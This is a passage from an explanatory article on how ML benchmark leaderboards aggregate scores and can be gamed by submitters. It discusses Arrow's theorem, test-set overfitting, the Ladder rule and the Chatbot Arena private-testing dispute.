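Under mean win rate, X and Y tie with ten wins each over the other models, and Z has seven. If a fourth model, W, ranks immediately below Y on every task, Y gains nine wins and X gains six. Y then leads X 19 to 16, although the order of X, Y and Z on each task hasn't changed. W could be a slightly weaker version of Y, so Y's developer could break the tie by submitting it.

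### Arrow's theorem and what it means for benchmarks

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every such problem. Suppose there are at least two voters and three models, and the rule must turn any possible set of votes into a consistent ranking. It cannot always meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one model to another, the final ranking does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
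- The order of two models depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Mean win rate breaks the last condition, as W shows. Pairwise majority satisfies it but can fail to produce a ranking. The theorem does not cover the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores, but the mean assumes that a point is worth the same on every dataset. If scores run from 20 to 90 on one dataset and from 88 to 92 on another, the first will largely determine the result.

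Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters. For seven benchmarks that rank models by average score, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on a task but should not change their order. They then searched for the mix of correct and random answers that changed the overall ranking most. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the ranking could change (the correlation was 0.96). On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagreed a lot, the mix they found reversed the order of 54% of the pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, it reversed 12%.

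These are worst cases, and the search could leave as little as about 1% of a task's answers intact, which almost removes the task. When at least half the answers had to stay intact, the worst mixture on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed 13% of pairs. Adding random answers has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the task's weight, so the finding is that weights matter most when tasks measure different things. The owner of a varied benchmark should therefore explain the weights with particular care, but need not avoid varied tasks.

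Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate by adding weaker models to a ranking of the top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, this could move a leading model by at least half the length of that ranking. But on seven of the eleven, half the length was only two places, because they had 26 models each and the top fifth was about five models.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined when these problems disappear. They used results from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and treated metrics as voters. On formal logic, using accuracy, speed and answer length as the metrics, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44, adding one model reversed the order of two others under a rule based on average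 ranks.

Those counts show how often a bad case exists, but most cases were not bad. When the researchers tried 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random votes. One reason is that metrics often rank models in a regular pattern. Suppose the models are ordered from small to large, and each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics and no ties, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. The high success rate may not hold for a long leaderboard, because 60 of the 83 sets had only three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to have this pattern.

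Three accuracy metrics always produced a consistent ranking, while one accuracy metric combined with speed and length did so 80.84% of the time. But HELM's accuracy metrics are all versions of exact matching that differ in how much extra text or formatting they allow. Three of them will usually rank models the same way, and together they will outvote speed and length. An owner who uses a voting rule therefore still sets weights by choosing which metrics to include.

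If the votes form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the owner can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. This is less convenient than a ranking but more accurate than an order the votes do not support. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a clear winner but no full ranking, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

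### How many datasets a developer would need to rig

A developer can cheat by training a model on a benchmark's test data. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place under each rule. They repeated the calculation with each model as the cheater, for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the median number of datasets needed.

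| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig, as a simple example shows. Suppose the leader scores 70% on every dataset and a cheating developer's model scores 60%. Training on a dataset gives the model a perfect score there, 30 points above the leader, which offsets a 10-point deficit on three others. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer must train on a quarter of the datasets to tie. Now suppose the leader beats 95% of models on every dataset and the developer's model beats 50%. First place on a dataset puts the model only 5 points of win rate above the leader, and it stays 45 points behind on every other dataset, so the developer must train on 90% of all datasets to tie.

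The calculations favour the developer by assuming that training on a dataset always gives a perfect score, never harms performance elsewhere and does not affect other models. In practice, leaked data may help only partly. If training raised the score in the example to 75% instead of 100%, the developer would need to train on two-thirds of the datasets under the arithmetic mean. If 75% was still enough for first place on each dataset, the figure for mean win rate would remain 90%. Assuming perfect scores may therefore exaggerate the difference between the rules.

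The medians also describe a typical model, but the most worrying cheater is probably one whose model is already near the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach or keep first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only the existing leader could. The arithmetic mean is again easier to game, but 22 models from a small number of developers are too few to measure the difference precisely.

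Under mean win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This gives little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem for both benchmarks with standard software.

Mean win rate has the disadvantage of depending on which models take part. HELM first adopted it because its tests used metrics with different scales. In 2025 its newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to the average score, partly because of this dependence and partly because small changes in a score could have a large effect on win rates. The study does not cover cheating by entering extra models, as Y's developer could do with W. An owner who uses mean win rate could reduce this risk by calculating it against a fixed, published list of models.

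### When a difference in rank is statistically supported

A fair aggregation rule can still separate models that are practically equal. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also met three conditions:

- Its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across datasets.
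- It won on more than 60% of the datasets.
- No removal of 20% or fewer of the datasets would reverse the order.

Between 39% and 75% of pairs failed at least one condition. The highest figure came from a forecasting benchmark scored by squared error. With absolute error, the share for the same models and data fell to 62%, because squaring gives one unusual dataset a much larger effect.

The condition about removing datasets is quite demanding. On MMLU, a lead fails if removing the 11 of 57 subjects most favourable to the leading model would reverse it. Leads may also fail because the datasets measure different abilities, and then more data would not help. Oh accepts that an engineer in a hurry can reasonably choose the model with the best average, but objects to calling that model the "state of the art" without further evidence. The distinction is useful to, for example, a school looking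 for a model to tutor chemistry, which should check the chemistry results before relying on an average over 57 subjects.

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) points out that each entry on an agent leaderboard combines a language model with a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around it. A higher rank may reflect a better scaffold, so it does not show that the language model is better.

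Huang asks what quantity a score is meant to estimate and then gives each pair of agents the first of these labels that applies:

1. *Unsupported*, if one agent has no results for part of what the comparison covers.
2. *Verifier-sensitive*, if experts and an automatic judge choose different winners.
3. *Underpowered*, if the 95% interval for the difference includes zero or the difference is under 2 percentage points.
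4. *Target-sensitive*, if a different mix of tasks changes the winner or moves the gap by clearly more than 2 points.
5. *Stable*, if none of these applies.

In simulations where the right label was known, the procedure found it at least 95% of the time. Huang then applied it to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. Two of the leading entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two problems.

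Part of this uncertainty comes from Huang's decision to give each repository equal weight, which means a few problems from a small repository can have a large effect on a score. One leading entry's score had an interval of about 15 points, roughly twice as wide as the usual interval for a score near 79% on 500 problems. Equal weights are reasonable for someone who wants an agent that works on many kinds of software, but a reader interested only in these 500 problems could draw somewhat firmer conclusions.

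Even so, small leads on 500 problems are hard to confirm. If two equally good agents get different results on 60 of the problems, the standard error of the gap between them is about √60 / 500, or 1.5 percentage points, so a lead of less than 3 points could easily be luck. Comparing many pairs makes false differences more likely. If all ten leading agents were equally good, we would still expect 95% intervals to show a difference in about two of the 45 pairs. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, none of the 45 pairs still showed a difference. The ordinary interval is enough for comparing two agents chosen in advance, but a claim that one agent is the best of ten needs the wider intervals.

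Other decisions by the task owner can also change which agent ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts at web tasks, human experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest success rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the automatic judge, GPT-4o came first. The judge accepted 18% of the attempts that the experts had marked as failures. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on success alone, but the cheaper o4-mini overtook it when the score deducted more than about 5 percentage points of success for each dollar of cost per attempt. The success rates of the four agents compared were too close to separate statistically, so cost would be a sensible way to choose between them.

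Close ranks can be reliable. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, all 66 comparisons among the top 12 agents were stable when Huang changed the mix of benchmarks. However, Huang could not measure the uncertainty from individual tasks, because the leaderboard's owners had published only total scores for each benchmark. A task owner who publishes the result of every attempt, even without the questions, lets readers measure that uncertainty themselves.

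## Submission limits and leaderboard feedback

The margins of error in a ranking are calculated on the assumption that nobody has used the test to improve a model. On most leaderboards, however, submitters change a model, enter it again, and keep the change if the score rises. Some of these changes improve the model, but others just happen to suit the test questions, and their gains disappear on fresh data. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*. It can happen even when submitters never see the answers, because they learn a little about them from each score, and the task owner decides how much they can learn.

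### What the owner can limit

Owners can usually cap the number of entries, but the default limit can be high. On EvalAI, another contest site, it is 100,000 entries a day, according to *Challenge configuration*, a guide for owners.

The owner can also divide the test set into public and private parts, as Kaggle does. Submitters answer every question without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public score during the contest, and the best private score wins. On Codabench, owners can get a similar result with two phases, because the platform can rerun every successful entry from one phase on the next phase's data. Splitting the test set makes both scores less precise. If the pharmacy school keeps 280 of its 400 questions private, the standard error of a final score near 76% rises from 2.1 to 2.6 points. The public score, based on the other 120 questions, has a standard error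 of 3.9 points.

A team's leaderboard score also depends on how many of its entries count. Suppose a team enters 20 models that would each get 76% in the long run, with independent errors. On 400 questions, the best of the 20 will score about 80%, and the extra four points will be luck. Showing each team's latest entry instead of its best helps only a little, since the team can enter its best model again. Luck also raises the published score when a company tests several versions in private and publishes only the best, as companies have done on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For a final private score, the owner can ask each team to choose one or two entries in advance.

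Rounding hides small differences between scores, but only if the owner rounds them everywhere. Unless the owner hides it, submitters on Codabench can download the scoring program's output, which may contain the unrounded score. If submitters upload code, logs can also reveal the test questions, because the code could print them into its own log. Owners can also give each entry a page of detailed results. If that page lists the yes/no questions an entry got wrong, a submitter can work out the whole answer key from one entry.

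### How scores give away the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a submitter can climb a leaderboard without reading the questions. Suppose the school runs a yes/no contest with 100 public and 200 private questions. The submitter proceeds as follows:

1. Answer all 300 questions at random, and enter 200 such sets of answers.
2. Keep the sets with a public score above 50%. There will be about 92 of them, with an average score of about 54%.
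3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sets give, and enter the result.

This final entry will get about 80% of the public questions right, but only about 50% of the private ones. A smaller case with five public questions and three kept sets shows how the vote raises the score:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
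| Set 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 60% |
| Set 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 60% |
| Set 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 80% |

Each kept set is right slightly more often than wrong on the public questions, and the sets make different mistakes, so the majority vote cancels many of them. On the private questions, the kept sets and their majority vote are still no more accurate than random guessing.

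The false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public questions. With 100 public questions, the final submission would score about 60% after 20 random submissions and 97% after 1,000. With 4,000 public questions, it would score only about 61% after 1,000. Limiting submissions and using large test sets both reduce the false gain. Rounding scores helps less, because the attack still works if the rounding is no coarser than 1/√n. Rounding scores to two decimal places would not stop it on a public set of 10,000 questions or fewer.

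Perhaps without realising it, a submitter who tries 200 small changes to a model and combines the ones that raised the public score is doing much the same thing as entering random answers, which few people would do in earnest.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder. The owner sets a margin, and the leaderboard compares each new entry with the team's best published score. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point and 400 public questions, a team might see this:

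| Entry | Correct answers | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | 76.25% | 76% |
| 2 | 307 | 76.75% | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 75.00% | 76% |
| 4 | 309 | 77.25% | 77% |

The team cannot tell that its second entry did better than its third. In the random-answer attack, the attacker relies on small differences like this one to decide which sets to keep.

The Ladder's guarantee concerns the gap between a team's published score and the true score of its best model so far, meaning the score that model would get on endless new questions. With a well-chosen margin, the largest gap at any point in the contest is very likely to be at most of the order of

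(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This holds no matter how the team uses the scores. If the leaderboard publishes every score, the random-answer attack produces a gap on the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 questions, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but raises the Ladder's limit by only 11%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

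The proof works by counting the possible sequences of replies a team could receive. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the team enters. Every other reply repeats the old score, so a short list of which entries raised the score, and to what value, is enough to reconstruct all the replies. This limits the number of possible sequences. Since the team chooses each model in response to the replies so far, it also limits the number of models the team could enter. With a large enough test set, the scores of all those possible models, including the ones the team does enter, will very probably be accurate. If the leaderboard published exact scores instead, each entry could receive any of n + 1 replies, so the number of possible sequences would multiply with every entry.

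The guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's formula gives 95% confidence only that the published score is within about 22 points of the true score. With a million questions, the bound is still about 3.5 points.

The Ladder did much better in their simulations. They used a version that sets the margin automatically, because an owner may not know in advance what margin to choose. It compares the new entry with the team's best one question by question, and publishes the new score if the gain is larger than one standard error. Suppose two entries differ on 20 of 400 questions. If the new entry is right on 13 of these and the old one on 7, the gain is 1.5 points and the standard error is 1.1, so the leaderboard publishes the new score. With a split of 12 to 8, the gain is 1 point, so the leaderboard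 keeps the old score.

Blum and Hardt simulated the random-answer attack on a contest with 4,000 public and 8,000 private answers. On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between public and private scores grew quickly with the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the gap stayed small, at about what luck alone would give the best random entry. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The top ten barely changed, with a few swaps between fifth and eighth place. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps against real submitters.

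A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own best score. According to a calculation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) adds randomness to the rule, which reduces the amount of test data needed. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as much test data, compared with 8 times for the original Ladder.

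### Overfitting on Kaggle

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 entries each (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Submitters saw only their public scores until a contest ended, so public scores well above private ones would suggest overfitting. For the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the researchers compared the two scores for all entries and then for the top 10%. They also calculated how large a gap to expect from randomly dividing the questions into public and private sets.

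They found little overfitting. The most popular of these contests had 35,247 entries, and gains on its public questions came with similar gains on the private ones. Among the top entries in the four most popular contests, the largest systematic gaps between public and private scores were about 1 point, and in one of those cases the private scores were higher.

Average gaps were noticeably larger in five of the 34 contests, all of which had unusual test data. One did not divide its data at random, and another drew all its test examples from seven people. The other three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. They could not rule out mild overfitting in the other contests, because gaps were often larger than a random division would produce, especially among the best entries.

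Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and awards prizes on the private score, so teams have limited opportunity to overfit to the public questions and little to gain from it. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable, but they did not compare contests with and without such limits, so their data cannot answer the question.

Small differences in score can still change who wins. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, since nearly tied entries can swap places by chance. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites their work as showing that public rankings predict private ones remarkably well, which is a stronger claim than the study tested.

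More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and chose the best combination twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set.

Choosing models by their test-set scores raised those scores, but often by less than other sources of chance variation, such as how the data were divided. When Fregonara and colleagues chose every model this way, the rankings barely changed. But comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data was unfair, so a task owner needs one rule for everybody. The experiment is weaker evidence about submitters who learn from each score, because the researchers picked all the settings at random.

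### Why ordinary submitters overfit so little

One explanation is that many submitters follow something like the Ladder without being told to. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats their best one, they learn little about the test set.

Another is that their models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. If two models get nearly the same photographs right, an unusually easy test set raises both scores, and entering the second model adds little chance of a lucky score.

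To measure the effect, Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on 50,000 photographs and still have 95% confidence that every score was within 1 point of the truth. The usual formula gives 257,397 models, and accounting for the models' similarity gives about four times as many. Both figures assume that nobody uses earlier scores to design later models. They also mention evidence that tests with many possible answers per question are harder to overfit to, and a theory that people make limited use of scores they saw long ago.

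These explanations depend largely on how people usually behave. A submitter trying to exploit a leaderboard can enter very different models, record every score and act on tiny differences. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of several drug-research leaderboards.

### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

The Ladder also assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. If readers can change the weights, as on Dynabench, many more entries can set a record. Suppose three models enter a benchmark with two tasks, in this order:

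| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| R | 10% | 90% | 50% |

With equal weights, R does not beat Q, so the leaderboard can keep showing the old score. If readers can also rank by Task 2 alone, R sets a record on that task, and the leaderboard has to reveal something about R.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) calculates how much test data an owner needs if readers can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the worst-case requirement grows as log k, where k is the number of submissions, just as it would if nobody learned from earlier scores. But it rises exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k, and this takes only of the order of log k criteria. Going from 1,000 submissions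 to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Naming only the winner for each weighting, without its score, does not avoid the √k requirement. The result describes only how the requirement grows, so an owner cannot use it to calculate how large a particular test should be.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. Each entry was a router, a program that sends each question to one of two existing models, in this case chosen at random. They combined the successful routers by majority vote, as in the yes/no contest. In one condition, the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. In the other, it published an entry's score on every task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table shows how often the final router came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back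 for checking.

| Benchmark | Scores on each task | Overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

Publishing scores for each task made the attack more successful on all four benchmarks, but publishing only overall records was still far from safe on three of them. Requiring a margin helped. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut the attack's success rates to 66.8% and 8.4%, but larger margins can also hide real improvements.

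The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. At five entries a day, that would take more than a year on LiveBench and almost 18 years on each of the others. The success rate rose quickly before levelling off, so an attacker might need fewer submissions, but a firm limit on entries and accounts would still be a good defence. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development.

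An owner who wants to offer adjustable weights can reduce the risk by restricting the choice, for example by letting readers rank by only one criterion at a time. With that rule, ten criteria and a margin of 10 points, at most 101 entries in a row can each set a record. With free choice of weights, the maximum can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. However, the restriction prevents some readers from making the comparison they need. It also fails if the leaderboard displays the score on every criterion, because anyone can then apply their own weights in a spreadsheet.

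Publishing the result of every attempt would help readers judge whether a lead is real, but it would also give submitters even more to learn from. To ease this conflict, the owner could show one overall score under a rule like the Ladder while the test is open. Once it closes to new entries, the owner could release the detailed results and let readers set the weights. If the leaderboard has no closing date, the owner could release them each time a new set of questions replaces the old one.

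## Private testing, unequal access and conflicts of interest

Submitters cannot copy the answer key on Chatbot Arena, because it has none. Anyone can visit the site, type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later took the name LMArena, and is now simply Arena. Its organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that

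P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena reports the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A lead of 20 points means a model should win about 53% of votes against its rival, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. Two models' scores can be compared even if voters never judged them against each other, as long as both were judged against some of the same models.

A rule can apply equally to every submitter and still help some more than others. Permission to test any number of models in private helps a company with 27 versions more than a university with one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for such advantages in about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often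 than they expected. The organisers answered them point by point in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Together, the two sets of figures settle more of the dispute than either side's summary suggests.

### Private testing before release

A company can ask Arena to test an unreleased model. The model appears in votes under a codename, and the company learns the model's score privately. The score goes on the leaderboard if the company releases the model, and otherwise the public never sees it.

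To find out who was testing models privately, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta in March, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and the start-up Reka had one. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates, since a model's answer can be wrong, and the three months included Meta's preparations for a launch. LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply.

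The model that Meta then put forward caused a separate dispute. Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the public version lacked the ranked one's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the public version to the site. It said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to voters.

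Singh and colleagues call private testing of many variants an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the system had capacity for. It said large companies tested more variants because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

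Both accounts can be largely true. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants, so the 2024 policy evidently had not made this plain. Cohere learned of the practice only by asking about something else. It had not tested privately before then, and it got access after it asked. The audit therefore gives good evidence that not all companies knew about the option, but much weaker evidence that LMArena refused any company that asked for it. The absence of academic models fits either explanation, since a university may have only one version to test.

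LMArena kept its promise. The permission appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* and in the current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The current rules also address the confusion over Llama 4. A company that wants a score at launch for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested.

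### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good, and chance in the voting gives each score a standard error of 10 points. A model in evenly matched contests reaches that precision after about 1,200 votes, a little above the minimum of 1,000 that Arena requires. Some of the 27 will be lucky. If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be too high by

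expected excess = m(n) × standard error

where m(n) depends on the number of variants: 0.56 for 2, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of the 27 should therefore score about 20 points too high. By publishing only that one, the company gains 20 points without having built a better model.

A score based only on new votes doesn't have this bias. The company chose its winner because of luck in the old votes, and new voters are as likely to be harsh as generous. If Arena pools the old votes with the new, the bias shrinks as the old votes become a smaller share of the total. With 1,200 old votes and 2,000 new ones, it falls from 20 points to 7.5. With 10,800 new votes, it falls to 2.

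LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it fades to zero as votes come in. The formula above gives a similar result. The standard error after 3,000 votes is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The bias is small and temporary, as LMArena says, but it is largest on launch day, when journalists and customers are most likely to look. At the time, LMArena announced a pre-tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counting those from before its release. A launch-day score could therefore be based entirely on the votes the company had used to choose which variant to release.

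In its reply, LMArena planned to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the rule it adopted in September 2025, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that took part anonymously before its release is tagged "preliminary", even if it was the only one the company tested, until it has "enough" fresh votes. Arena does not say how many are enough, or whether the earlier votes still count once the tag is removed. It would be able to exclude them, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. The changelog gives no reason for that change, which may have had nothing to do with private testing.

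Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported larger gains. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the body of the paper gives about 50 points from 20. The same simulation cannot have produced both, because more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena objected that the result depends on the spread of the simulated scores, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen this spread arbitrarily. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of 27 points, and 100 points from 10 variants requires 65. Chance in the voting could not produce either spread after a thousand votes, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants.

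The company's gain depends on how much the variants really differ. The table shows how far the top scorer should be above the average variant if there are 27 variants, each with a standard error of 10 points.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Lead at launch | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

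In the last row, fresh votes would remove 9 points and leave 36, so the company has found a variant that voters really do prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It is a benefit for someone who wants the model that Arena's voters like most.

Other readers may still draw the wrong conclusion about which company builds better models. Suppose one company's variants have true scores that average 1,200 points and another's average 1,220, both with a standard deviation of 20. The first company tests 27 variants and releases the top scorer, which has a true score of about 1,236. The second submits one variant without testing it, and that variant's expected score is 1,220. The leaderboard ranks the two released models correctly, but the second company's variants are better on average. The variants may also differ mainly in style. If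 a company picks the most cheerful one, it may gain votes with a model that is no more useful to a programmer.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. The gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, but a company can still gain from noise by publishing the higher of two scores. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate how much companies usually gain.

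Circumstantial evidence also suggests that private testing had gone on for some time. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could have developed a new model in a week, and infer that it was testing several at once. Their inference is plausible, but it does not show how many models Google had tried.

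"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant, with no retractions, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has done neither. It won't stop testing a public model once the test has begun, but a company can still withdraw an unreleased one. Arena's stated policy is to rank only models that the public can use. That is reasonable for people choosing a model, but the Llama 4 version that reached second place was not the one Meta released. Arena could keep this policy and still show the number of variants tested beside each score, so that readers could estimate the size of the bias.

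### How often each model appears

The organisers also decide how often each model takes part. More votes make a model's score more precise without making it higher, but they give its maker more of the public's prompts. For each company, Singh and colleagues measured the highest share of a day's votes that included any one of its models. It was 34% for OpenAI and for Google, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

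They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data over the whole period and Google's received 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models that were more fully open received 8.9%.

LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open models. Adding open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Under either definition, data is still concentrated at the top, since two companies received about as much as all 124 open models together.

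Unequal shares do not by themselves show favouritism, because a company with many models on the site will collect more votes even if each model appears equally often. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a website that depends on volunteers, but the practice gives the most data to companies that are already ahead, which can help them stay ahead.

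Singh and colleagues preferred a rule that the organisers themselves had proposed in 2024. It chooses each pair of models according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about which is better:

P(a) ∝ √(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here a is a pair of models, n is the number of votes on it so far, and V is the estimated variance of its result. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other has 1,000, the rule picks the first about 31 times as often. It gives more votes to models that have few, regardless of who made them. However, visitors would see more weak models and might not come back.

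Arena has since moved some way towards equal treatment. Public models' chances of appearing are now "typically uniform", though Arena adjusts them to protect the leaderboard and the user's experience. In April 2026 the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed extra appearances for new and leading models as an example. The current version omits this example, so outsiders now know less about when Arena departs from equal chances. At least 20% of votes must be between two public models, so up to 80% can involve a model still in private testing.

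Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to contests between models that appear often. Arena says this keeps scores unbiased regardless of how it chooses the pairs. The reweighting also increases the margin of error and produces more ties. It can correct the ranking for unequal exposure, but the companies whose models appeared most often still have the extra prompts.

Votes on randomly chosen models can still favour a popular company. In March 2026, Arena began to interrupt 10% of its one-to-one chats with a contest between two randomly chosen models. Arena reported in May, when it added these votes to the rankings, that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. A company with many users on the site would therefore have had an advantage in many contests. Arena added a term to its statistical model to remove this advantage,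 and another to correct for a tendency to prefer the answer on the left.

### What the extra data is worth

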